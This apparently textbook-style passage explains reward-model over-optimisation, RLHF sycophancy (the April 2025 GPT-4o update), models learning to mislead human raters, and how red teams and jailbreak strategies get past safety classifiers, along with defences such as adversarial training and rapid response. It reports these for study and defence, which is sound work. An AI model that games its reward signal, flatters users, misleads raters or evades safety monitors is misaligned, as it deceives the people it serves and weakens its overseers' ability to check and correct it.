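Random noise in the scorer can't explain the fall. If a score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing higher scores would still select for better answers. The expected gain in quality for each extra point of score would be

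*variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)*

With equal variances, half of every point gained would be real improvement. Quality would rise more slowly than the score, but it would never decline. Quality declines only if the scorer's errors grow as the outputs become less like its training examples. For instance, if longer answers were always better in those examples, the scorer may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues think errors of this kind account for most of *β*.

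An obvious weakness of the experiment is that no people did the labelling. The gold scorer and its proxies share an architecture and may resemble each other more than they resemble a person. The labels also lacked the random disagreement found in human labels.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, addressed a question that Gao and colleagues had left open, namely how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their mathematical model, the gain grows roughly as

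*√min(log M, K)*

where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the scorer and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Doubling the comparisons adds only about 0.7 to log *M*, so it justifies only about 0.7 more divergence. Going further risks over-optimisation.

A 70-billion-parameter gold scorer labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained proxies of up to 4 billion parameters on them. With error-free labels, the square root of log *M* accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 48% to 57% for a straight line in *M*. When the researchers added random disagreement that changed a third of the labels, the square-root formula accounted for about 95% or 96%.

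The returns to extra data clearly diminish fast, but the exact formula is less certain. For the smallest proxy, plain log *M* fitted almost equally well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Aouad and colleagues did not use human labels or train a generator by reinforcement learning. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed generator, so their results confirm the general shape of the curves under favourable conditions.

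### What a KL penalty can prevent

A KL penalty counters over-optimisation by penalising outputs that are rare under the original generator. A generator that always wrote the matches ending would have a divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9, from the original, while one that always wrote the feast would have a divergence of only log 10, or 2.3. With the logarithm of the safe score as the reward, the matches ending earns just 0.05 more than the feast, so the penalty outweighs the classifier's mistake whenever *β* (here the weight on divergence) is above 0.011, or 1/92, the same tipping point as before.

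The penalty applies regardless of why an output is rare, so it would discourage a brilliant new ending as strongly as a dangerous one. A developer also has to choose the penalty's size without knowing where true quality peaks.

Gao and colleagues found that, at any given divergence, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early. They cautioned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings. Early stopping is still useful if the developer stops near the gold score's peak.

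### Fixed scorers and fresh labels

A reward model usually learns from outputs that the generator produced before training. As training changes the generator, its outputs become less like those examples. If the reward model stays fixed, it is therefore least reliable on the outputs that training makes more common.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) saw this happen in video games and simulated robotics. Their system normally collected comparisons of short clips throughout training, so the reward model could learn from the player's latest behaviour. In one experiment, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning. In the table-tennis game Pong, the resulting player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, leading to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

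The comparisons in that experiment came from the game's true score, so human error can't explain the odd play. But the comparisons covered only the early behaviour, and a beginner's clips presumably show many more ways to lose a point than to win one.

Refreshing the scorer helps because an over-optimised generator produces the examples the scorer was missing. At a strength of 92, half of the dragon stories end with matches, so anyone labelling a fresh batch would notice at once. The corrected labels would then lower the score of that ending.

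Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that dividing the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds, and retraining the scorer before each, should raise the final gold score by *βd log k*. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. They assumed that *α* and *β* stay constant between rounds, but had not tested this.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds, each time collecting new comparisons from a gold scorer, retraining the proxy and training the generator again. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on a reward model.) After the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200. In the fourth round it stayed above zero even at high divergence, if the generator had restarted from its original version each time.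 Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Pooling the comparisons from all the rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size, but training the scorer then takes more compute each round. Restarting the generator was also important, because generators that continued from an over-optimised version recovered poorly. Training had already narrowed the range of outputs they could learn from. Blending the old and new parameters helped on average but did not fix the worst cases. The generator had only 410 million parameters and the scorers 70 or 160 million, so the number of useful rounds may differ in a commercial system.

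### When the scorer never stops changing

GANs are the extreme case of refreshing the classifier, because they retrain the discriminator after every generator step or every few steps. The generator then has no fixed target to exploit, but training may never converge.

In the dragon story, the best discriminator against the generator's original endings scores the feast highest. If the generator trains for too long before the discriminator's next update, it will write nothing but feasts. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of this problem, usually called mode collapse. At the next update, feasts make up 30% of human stories and 100% of generated ones, so the discriminator lowers their score to 0.23. Truces, which the generator has stopped writing, now score close to 1. The generator may switch entirely to truces, whose score drops to 0.33 at the following update, and then to battles or back to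 feasts.

Smaller steps make such jumps less likely but may not stop the cycling. In a simple game, one player adjusts a number *x* to make the product *x · y* smaller, while the other adjusts *y* to make it larger. The solution is for both numbers to be zero. If the players move at the same time, each by a tenth of the gradient, they circle around zero and drift outwards by about 0.5% per step, doubling their distance from the solution after about 140 steps. If they take turns, they circle without getting any closer. Real networks are far more complicated, but the example shows that two models can each be updated by a sensible rule without reaching a stable result.

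The opposite problem arises when the discriminator is too good. In the original GAN objective, the generator's training signal shrinks with the discriminator's score, *D*. A generated output that scores 0.5 produces a signal of 0.5 (measured at the discriminator's final layer, just before the conversion to a probability), while one that scores 0.001 produces a signal of 0.001. The signal therefore almost disappears when the generator is at its worst, a problem called vanishing gradients. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed having the generator maximise log *D* instead of minimising log(1 − *D*), so that an output with a score of 0.001 produces a signal of 0.999.

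Language models trained against a discriminator can have a similar problem. GRPO trains a model on the differences in score between its answers to the same prompt, so if the discriminator gives every answer the same very low score, the model has nothing to learn from.

Training a reward model and a generator against each other is unstable, which *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) attributes to the same moving target. The paper uses rejection sampling to simplify the process. Another partial remedy is to keep old examples, as Ma and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues did.

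### Making the scorer harder to exploit

Larger scorers over-optimise less, but a developer can't always use one, because reward models usually start from large language models that are expensive to train. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studies scoring each output with several reward models instead. Suppose a second classifier gives the matches ending 0.3 instead of 0.999 and agrees with the first about the rest. The average is about 0.65, so the ending can no longer score higher than the feast. Taking the lower score is safer still. Combining the scores doesn't help, though, if both classifiers make the same mistake.

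Averaging scorers has shown only a modest benefit. Wolf and colleagues averaged the scorers from successive rounds and found no clear gain over using the newest one alone. Ensembles did better when the individual scorers were larger, and by the fourth round they nearly matched the results of pooling all the data. An ensemble also takes more compute to run, since several models must score each output.

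A developer could instead lower the score wherever the reward models disagree. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement had almost no correlation with quality for ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 for unusual answers chosen to produce disagreement. A penalty on disagreement could therefore catch strange outputs but add noise to the comparison of normal ones. A scorer that is too pessimistic also makes the generator avoid good answers, according to *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*.

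Bukharin and colleagues found new training examples by training a generator to produce answers that one reward model scored above average and another scored very low. They paired about 1,000 of these with ordinary answers, labelled the ordinary ones as better, and retrained the first reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer found answers that met both scoring conditions.

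Before this retraining, the search had found errors in three of the best public reward models of the time. Human judges confirmed the error in 100% of sampled cases for a 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter model. The sample was only about 50 cases per model, but it suggests that size gives limited protection against a targeted search for errors.

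With the retrained scorer, a generator could train for two to three times as many steps and still be better than at the start. Its best quality improved only slightly, so the main benefit is more leeway in deciding when to stop training. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding many more than 1,000 examples made the results worse, probably because the examples were too alike. The search relies on disagreement between two reward models, so it misses any error they share.

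The protection may also be narrow. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) compared several kinds of adversarial training for reward models and search engines. They found that training on one kind of error often failed to prevent others. Combining complementary kinds of training gave stronger protection and improved accuracy on ordinary text. Reward models trained this way also reduced reward hacking in the generators that learned from them.

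None of these methods removes every error, so training against a safety monitor can still teach a model to escape it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The unreliable signal came partly from real users, whose approval is an imperfect measure of whether an answer is good for them.

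OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a ChatGPT update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down often identifies a real fault, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

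The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests before its release, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions in actual use, seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about the change in tone and style. But they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

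The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data that had just become a training signal. If users reward agreement, a model trained to please them will also do well in a test of how much it pleases them. The expert testers judged the model more independently, but their doubts were harder to quantify.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests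 look good.

It is unclear how much of the change came from the thumbs data alone, because OpenAI had also altered how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the problem more generally as too much focus on short-term feedback.

### Raters who approve of wrong answers

Gao and colleagues' experiments leave out a second source of over-optimisation, the gap between what labellers choose and what they want. Their paper cites an early example in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. More data, larger scorers and ensembles can bring the score closer to the labels, but they don't close this gap. If the labels favour answers that only look right, the generator will learn to produce such answers.

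Wen and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), tested whether this happens with language models. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems were correct. After ordinary RLHF, the answers were more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems. Reviewers with more time would probably catch more errors, but labellers who have to compare thousands of answers also work quickly.

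Replacing human judges with a language model doesn't necessarily help. Bukharin and colleagues asked people and language models to check the faulty answers that their search had found for the 70-billion-parameter reward model. Human judges confirmed that the faulty answer was the worse of the two in 83% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 71% and a 405-billion-parameter Llama model in only 24%. The language models faced a stricter test, because their preference counted only if it stayed the same when the two answers were swapped. Even so, the large difference between the two models suggests that whether a developer notices the fault can depend on the choice of judge.

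## How human reviewers find and correct failures

Developers usually correct a classifier by repeating a loop, and people take part in nearly every step:

1. Policy writers define what the classifier should block and what it should allow.
2. Labellers apply the definition to a first set of examples.
3. The developer trains the classifier on their labels.
4. Red-teamers search for examples that the classifier gets wrong.
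5. Labellers check what the red-teamers found, because red-teamers can misjudge the policy too.
6. The developer adds the confirmed failures to the training data and retrains the classifier.
7. The developer tests the new classifier, both on ordinary examples and against fresh attempts to make it fail.

Reviewers often find cases that the policy writers had not thought of, so the next round may begin with a policy change.

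Two labellers may disagree because one was careless, because the policy is vague or because the case is borderline. A third labeller will usually catch a careless label, and clearer instructions help when the policy is vague. For a borderline case, the developer has to decide whether it would be worse to block something harmless or to let something harmful through.

### Three rounds against an offensive-language classifier

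*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) ran this loop on a classifier for offensive messages. A message counted as offensive if it would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with someone the writer had just met online. The researchers trained the first classifier on comments Wikipedia editors had written to one another. They then asked crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, to write offensive messages that the classifier would mark as safe. Each worker could earn up to five points, with two tries at each point. After every 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier and started a new round.

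Workers scored an average of 4.56 points in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the newest one. This requirement made little difference, because fewer than 1% of the messages got past the newest classifier but not the original.

For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages with no classifier to beat. The researchers compared the resulting classifiers using F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that really are offensive) with recall (the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags):

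*F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)*

The adversarially trained classifier had an F1 of 67.6% on adversarial messages held back from training, against 41.8% for the one trained on ordinary offensive messages. But on the original Wikipedia test, three rounds of adversarial training lowered F1 from 83.4% to 78.0%. The classifier caught slightly more of the offensive comments, with recall rising from 82% to 86%, but the share of its flags that were correct (its precision) fell from 85% to 71%. Training on ordinary messages lowered precision only to 82%, so the adversarial messages seem to account for most of the drop.

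The workers also regained much of their advantage in a further round, when they wrote replies within a conversation and their average score went back up to 2.89. Some replies were offensive only in context. For example, when one person said they loved to read, the other answered that reading the menu didn't count. The classifier had learned from single messages, so it could not have detected such insults reliably. After the researchers trained classifiers on such replies, the best one had an F1 of 66.4% with the preceding conversation as input and 59.0% without it.

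### Twenty rounds of a different task

Three rounds may be too few to judge the method. Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran 20 in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), on a task unrelated to safety. Their classifier predicted whether a given sentence followed from a paragraph. To make so many rounds feasible, they used only ten paragraphs, on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday.

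In each round, three groups of crowdworkers each wrote 550 sentences. The first group had no model to fool, the second tried to fool a model that never changed, and the third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Workers in the last two groups earned a bonus for each sentence that fooled the model and passed a check by other workers.

The final test used about 1,000 sentences that the researchers and five outside specialists had written without trying to beat a model. Over the first four rounds, ordinary examples produced the most accurate classifier. Their benefit then levelled off, and adversarial examples produced better results. After 20 rounds, the classifier trained against the changing model reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the classifier trained on ordinary examples, which implies that the latter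 was about 79% accurate.

Adversarial examples cost about twice as much each as ordinary ones because they took longer to write and check. Wallace and colleagues still considered them better value, since adding more ordinary examples had almost stopped helping. Some of the advantage was specific to the model the workers had attacked. A newer model trained on the same data reached 85.8% with the adversarial examples and 83.1% with the ordinary ones.

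The gains did not extend to new subject matter. On two established tests of the same skill with other texts, all three kinds of training left accuracy roughly unchanged. After twenty rounds, the classifier could handle new sentences about the ten paragraphs, but it apparently had not learned to reason better in general. A guardrail trained on failures from one domain might have the same limitation.

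The experiment also gives some idea of how often people disagree about labels. Three workers first checked each sentence, and the researchers kept it if all three gave the same label. Otherwise they asked two more workers and kept the sentence only if four of the five agreed. If each worker is right 93.2% of the time, as on the specialists' sentences, and their mistakes are independent, this procedure would give about 96% of sentences the right label and fewer than one in 2,000 the wrong one, and discard about 4%.

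In fact, the researchers discarded 30% of the ordinary sentences and 37% of those written against the changing model. Some were spam or too badly written to use, but such a large difference suggests the workers' disagreements were concentrated on particular sentences. Discarding these sentences makes the remaining labels more reliable. It also removes borderline cases from the training data, though a guardrail will still have to classify them in use.

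### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Both experiments started from classifiers that people could fool easily. Redwood Research set itself the harder goal of making failures so rare that a system might never produce one in use. Its paper, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), used a deliberately simple task as a stand-in for cases where a single failure could be catastrophic. A generator received three sentences from a piece of fan fiction and had to write a fourth in which no one was injured.

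Under the policy, the new sentence broke the rule if, on its most natural reading, it introduced an injury to a living person or animal, or showed that an existing injury was worse than the reader would have expected. An injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut to count. Illness and death also counted. Labellers could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the researchers treated "unsure" as "yes" in training so that the classifier would err on the side of caution.

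The baseline classifier learned from about 166,000 labelled examples, chosen so that injuries were more common than in ordinary stories. The system generated sentences by rejection sampling with a threshold and a limit of 100 attempts per sentence.

Contractors then searched for sentences that described an injury but received a score below 0.05. The researchers collected three sets of adversarial examples and added them to the training data one after another:

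- 1,492 examples that contractors wrote by hand.
- 12,514 rewordings of the handwritten examples, which the language model GPT-3 produced and people then labelled.
- 4,904 examples that contractors made with an interface that helped them revise existing text and see how the score changed.

The contractors sometimes misjudged the policy. When they began using the interface, labellers confirmed an injury in only 40% of the contractors' submissions, were unsure about 30% and rejected the other 30%. After feedback, the confirmed share rose to 70%.

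In the final comparison, the researchers trained each classifier on the same total number of examples, removing an ordinary example for every adversarial one they added. This way, any improvement would come from the kind of data and not the amount.

### A very low threshold

The researchers wanted the lowest threshold that did not make the stories noticeably worse. They asked people to choose between filtered and unfiltered continuations, counting a tie as half a win for each. If filtering had no effect on quality, the filtered continuations would win 50% of the time. The researchers picked the lowest threshold at which they could be confident of a win rate of at least 48%. That threshold was about 0.002, so the system rejected any sentence to which the classifier assigned more than about a 0.2% probability of injury.

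Ziegler and colleagues tested the four classifiers on 100,033 new examples, of which 2,447 contained an injury.

| Training data | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Harmless sentences rejected | Filtered continuation preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| **With handwritten examples** | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| **With rewordings added** | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| **With interface-assisted examples added** | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

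The baseline classifier was extremely reliable before any adversarial training. About 2.4% of the generator's unfiltered sentences contained an injury. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that filtering with the baseline classifier at the low threshold reduced this to about 0.003%, or one sentence in 33,000. Nearly all of the improvement on ordinary stories therefore came from the choice of threshold.

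The threshold could be this low because rejecting a sentence did little harm. The classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but the generator could write another, and readers hardly noticed. A chatbot that refuses a quarter of harmless questions can't make up for it this way, because each user wanted an answer to the question they asked. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged that the same threshold might not suit other tasks.

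The test was too small to show whether adversarial training helped on ordinary stories. A classifier that averages anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 misses per test could plausibly miss two, so one several times better than the baseline might have had the same result. The test was also limited by its labels. The four classifiers missed four different sentences in total, and the researchers considered only one of them clearly injurious. In the other three, the injury was ambiguous or only implied. When failures are this rare, disagreement over the policy can affect the count as much as the classifier's mistakes.

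### Twice as long to find a failure

Adversarial training made deliberate searches for failures slower. Without the interface, contractors took an average of 20 minutes to find a failure in the baseline classifier and 44 minutes in the final one. With the interface, the averages were 13 and 26 minutes. Both comparisons suggest that the time roughly doubled, though the estimate for unaided contractors is rather imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 3.5 times as long.

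The first version of the paper reported that the interface made the search for failures ten times faster, based on a single contractor who needed three and a half hours to find one failure without it. In the later experiment, which had more contractors, the interface saved only about 35% to 40% of the time.

A targeted search is still far more efficient than random checking. At a failure rate of 0.003%, a reviewer would have to read about 33,000 filtered sentences, on average, to find one injury, while a contractor using the interface needed 13 minutes. But the two methods sample different failures, because contractors could write any continuation they liked, including ones the generator would almost never produce.

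The final classifier caught most of the examples that contractors had written to fool its predecessors. The examples that fooled it also fooled the earlier classifiers nearly as often, so most of its remaining faults predated the retraining. One researcher, who did not know which classifier each example had fooled, compared ten examples per classifier and judged the injuries missed by the later classifiers to be less severe.

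Redwood first presented these results as an encouraging advance, but later decided that its announcement had been too positive. The paper's lead author, dmz (2022), wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the team had fallen well short of its aim. The classifier still failed on random examples at about the same rate as before and still let through severe injuries. After the paper came out, one team member spent about 40 minutes with the interface and produced a sentence that plainly described a violent death. The classifier gave it a 0.1% probability of injury, below the threshold.

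A follow-up analysis raised doubts about what the classifier had learned. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it would have passed more than 99% of the interface-assisted examples in a held-back set, although labellers had found injuries in most of them. Dmz suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier giving slightly higher injury scores to text that looked like the contractors' work, without getting better at recognising injuries. A slight increase is enough to matter at a threshold of 0.002, but it would give little protection against an attacker with a different style.

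The team thought several of its choices had probably weakened the result, so it did not take the result as proof that adversarial training fails. The classifier had only 304 million parameters. Contractors had an incentive to push each score as low as possible, which led them to submit borderline injuries instead of severe ones. The researchers also updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the interface, so a trick that worked could keep working for weeks. The experiment by Wallace and colleagues supports this last explanation, since a model that changed every round produced better training data than a fixed one.

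The doubling is progress, but 44 minutes is not much of an obstacle. If every further effort of this size doubled the time again, six more would raise it to about 47 hours. Later doublings would probably take more work, because people tend to find the easiest failures first.

### Moderation of real traffic

A developer with a product in use can also find failures in the material that users send. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier from such material. The classifier covers sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and separately scores the most severe kinds of the first three. For those three, OpenAI's policy also describes what is acceptable, such as sex education or hate speech quoted in order to comment on it.

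The main difficulty was that unwanted content is rare. In a sample of users' prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. A labeller who read 10,000 random prompts would find about four of the former and two of the latter. OpenAI therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier helps to choose what people label next. The examples came from three streams:

- A random sample, which kept part of the data representative of real traffic.
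- Prompts that scored above a threshold, which were likely to contain unwanted content.
- Prompts that scored close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

Active learning produced up to 22 times as many unwanted examples as random sampling and improved the classifier's performance on rare categories by up to ten times. But the two streams selected by classifier score will miss a harmful prompt that the classifier confidently scores near zero. Only the random sample could include it, by chance, so red-teaming is still needed.

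The rarity of unwanted content also makes it hard to check the labellers. Someone who marked every prompt as free of hateful threats would agree with an expert auditor more than 99.9% of the time. For each category, OpenAI's auditors therefore reviewed ten examples that labellers had marked as unwanted, to look for false positives, and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%, to look for unwanted content the labellers had missed. OpenAI calculated F1 from these 20 examples, treating the auditors' labels as correct. Labellers and auditors discussed their disagreements in regular calibration sessions, and OpenAI made the instructions more precise.

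Some labels were still wrong. To find them, the researchers split the training data into two halves, trained a separate model on each and had each model score the other half. Auditors then checked a sample of the labels that didn't match the models' scores. If more than 30% of the sample was wrong, labellers reviewed all the mismatched examples again.

Classifiers can also learn the wrong rule from correctly labeled examples. The classifier learned to treat the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful by itself, probably because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained it were hateful. The researchers found such overfitted phrases by removing words from a training example until its score fell below 0.8, which revealed the words that had kept it high. They also ran red-team trials, in which people looked for weaknesses by hand. To fix the weaknesses that these methods exposed, they added training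 examples that people or a language model had written for the purpose.

An early version of the classifier gave the words "black women" a high score for hate. The researchers responded with 69,000 artificial sentences that applied insulting descriptions either to groups of people, which was hateful, or to objects such as blankets, which was not. The classifier could no longer do well by reacting to the name of a group or to a negative word alone. This reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. The classifier's average score for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551 on a measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect.

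The researchers used language models to write the first examples of self-harm, when real ones were too scarce to start the loop, and later to fill gaps in other rare categories. But the classifier got worse when they added twice as many unchecked artificial examples as there were labelled ones. They suspected that the errors in this data outweighed its benefits once they had enough good labels. Public datasets could also help at the beginning and do harm later, because they use different definitions and contain different kinds of text.

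### Specialists and contract labellers

Most people can learn to recognise an insult or an injury, but few can tell whether a question about nuclear engineering is dangerous. Developers have increasingly brought in specialists for such subjects, as Anthropic did with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). A specialist's findings help only if someone turns them into a label, a test or a decision. Anthropic built a classifier from the NNSA's warning signs, but OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite its expert testers' doubts. Some developers also pay outsiders for each failure they report, and some use language models to help find failures.

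The choice of reviewers affects which failures they find. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six public cases, including exercises at Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and an event at the hacker conference DEF CON. Crowdworkers and members of the public usually had a time limit and concentrated on harms that were easy to produce, so more complicated risks could go untested. Specialists generally had fewer limits on time and computing power, explored risks in more detail and sometimes had access to a model without its guardrails.

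Much of the labelling is poorly paid and some of it is distressing. In January 2023, TIME reported that workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and self-harm to help OpenAI build a tool for detecting toxic text. They were employed by Sama, an outsourcing company, and took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Some said the work had lasting psychological effects. OpenAI replied that harmful material had to be classified to keep it out of training data and to build detection tools, and that Sama was responsible for the workers' pay and mental-health care. Sama said it had offered counselling, but workers told TIME that the counselling was inadequate. Sama ended the contract early.

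In May 2023, more than 150 people who had done moderation or labelling work for companies behind products such as Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form a union. Pay and conditions are still hard to compare across the industry because the employer is often a contractor. In the cases that Feffer and colleagues studied, developers usually disclosed the cost of crowdsourced red-teaming, such as the hourly rate, but not what they had spent on specialists.

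Active learning makes each hour of labelling more useful to the developer, but it can worsen the psychological burden on labellers by showing them more disturbing text. A labeller reading 10,000 random prompts might see four about self-harm, and a 22-fold increase would raise that to nearly 90. Developers can limit each person's exposure or let workers decline certain categories, although this requires more labellers.

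### Is red-teaming too vague to support safety claims?

Developers and governments often cite red-teaming as evidence that a model is safe. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey of staff at leading AI companies in which 98% of respondents agreed that companies should commission outside red teams before releasing powerful models. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, mentioned red-teaming eight times. It defined the practice as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities, but did not specify which flaws to look for, who should look or what should happen afterwards.

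Feffer and colleagues argue that loose definitions of red-teaming let developers use the term to reassure regulators without committing to any particular standard, and that treating red-teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater". In the six cases they examined, some organisations ran a single round and others ran several. Some looked for one specific danger, while most looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. The public could see examples of what the red team found in only half of the cases. Anthropic released a full set of 38,961 attacks from one exercise, but there was no common format for reporting results.

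This vagueness matters most when a red team finds little. A confirmed failure proves that the failure is possible, however the team searched. If the team finds nothing, the model could be robust, the team could have had only an afternoon, or everyone could have tried the same few ideas. Readers can't tell which without knowing who searched, for how long and with what access.

Defenders of red-teaming can reply that its looseness is partly deliberate. Nobody can list all of a new model's failures in advance, so a broad instruction may turn up problems that a fixed test would miss. The six cases only partly support this, since testers with broad instructions and little time often returned to the same easy harms. Developers also have good reason to withhold some findings, because a detailed report on weapons-related failures could help people who want to cause harm. Feffer and colleagues accept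 that companies may do effective work in private and that red-teaming is valuable as one of several forms of evaluation. They object mainly to the conclusions that people draw from public accounts of it.

Their remedy is a list of questions for the organisers to answer. Before the exercise, the organisers should state which version of the model they are testing, which threat they have in mind and what would count as success. They should also record who took part and whether the testers' time, computing power and access resembled a real attacker's.

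Redwood's paper answers most of these questions. It defines an injury, gives the threshold, describes the contractors' methods and reports how long they took. The announcement was still overly positive, but these details let outsiders see that "more robust" meant the contractors took 26 minutes instead of 13. The final questions on the list concern the repair, including who is responsible for it and how anyone will check that it worked.

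## What a guardrail patch fixes and what it costs

Once reviewers have confirmed a failure, the developer must decide how broadly to correct it. The developer can block only the known case, retrain the classifier on similar cases, or change the threshold for all requests.

Suppose a harmful request gets past a chatbot's classifier because it scores 0.3 and the threshold for blocking is 0.5. The developer can add the text of that request to a blocklist within minutes. This will almost never block a harmless question, because hardly anyone asking one will type the same words. But it gives very little protection, since it stops only that wording.

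Retraining takes longer. The developer gathers or generates many requests that resemble the attack, adds harmless ones that look similar, and trains the classifier to tell them apart. If this works, the classifier will also give high scores to versions of the attack that nobody has reported yet. But it may learn too broad a rule, as Dinan and colleagues' offensive-language classifier seems to have done when adversarial training made it flag more harmless comments.

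Lowering the threshold to 0.25 requires no training. It blocks this request and every other harmful request that scores between 0.25 and 0.5. It also blocks all the harmless requests in that range, including those unrelated to the failure. It doesn't help against an attack that brings the score close to zero, because the developer would have to block nearly every request to stop that attack.

### Learning from one example

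*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a guardrail can be improved using a handful of its failures. It tested six published jailbreak strategies against GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models, each protected by a classifier that checked prompts before they reached the model. For each strategy, the defence was adapted using as few as one successful jailbreak, then tested on two kinds of new attack. Some used the same strategy to ask for other harmful things. Others used an altered version that had not been used to adapt the defence, to imitate attackers who modify a method once it stops working.

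A single example is too little to train on, so the researchers used a language model to generate more. The model summarised the strategy in the example and then wrote imitations aimed at other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts for each strategy. The researchers retrained the classifier on these imitations and on harmless prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. They then set its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged, because otherwise the classifier could have looked better just by blocking more prompts of every kind.

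After retraining on one example of each strategy, the success rate of attacks using the same strategy fell by 99.6% on average, and that of altered versions fell by 93.6%. If both kinds of attack had originally worked half the time, those using the same strategy would now work once in 500 attempts and the altered versions about once in 31. Retraining therefore generalised well beyond the example, but an attacker who altered the attack would still succeed 16 times as often as one who didn't.

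The researchers also tried a defence that needed fewer resources, in which a language model wrote text patterns to match the known jailbreaks. This is closer to blocking individual cases than retraining the classifier is. With one example of each strategy, the patterns cut the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but when the attacks changed, they lost much more of their effect than the retrained classifier did.

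Most of the classifier's advantage came from the number of imitations. When the researchers retrained it on only the original examples, repeated many times, attacks of both kinds still succeeded about 12% of the time. With 1,000 attempts at imitation per strategy, the rate was about 1.3%. Which model wrote the imitations mattered less. Going from the weakest model (8 billion parameters) to the strongest (405 billion) reduced the success rate by about 40%, though the rate did not fall steadily.

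These results probably overstate how well the method works, for two reasons. First, Peng and colleagues chose the altered attacks in advance, and nobody tried to defeat the retrained classifier. They warned that attackers who know how the response works might design new strategies around it. Second, the test of harmless prompts was easy because it used the same collection of conversations that had supplied the harmless training examples. The researchers noted that some of the classifier's apparent precision might come from adapting to that collection. The collection had also been filtered for inappropriate content, so it probably contained few of the borderline questions that a nurse or a security engineer would ask.

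Rapid response also depends on the developer noticing the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer could recognise a harmful answer afterwards but not in time to stop it, so the earliest attacks get through. That may be tolerable if an attacker needs many exchanges to do any damage, but rapid response is a poor defence where a single answer could cause serious harm.

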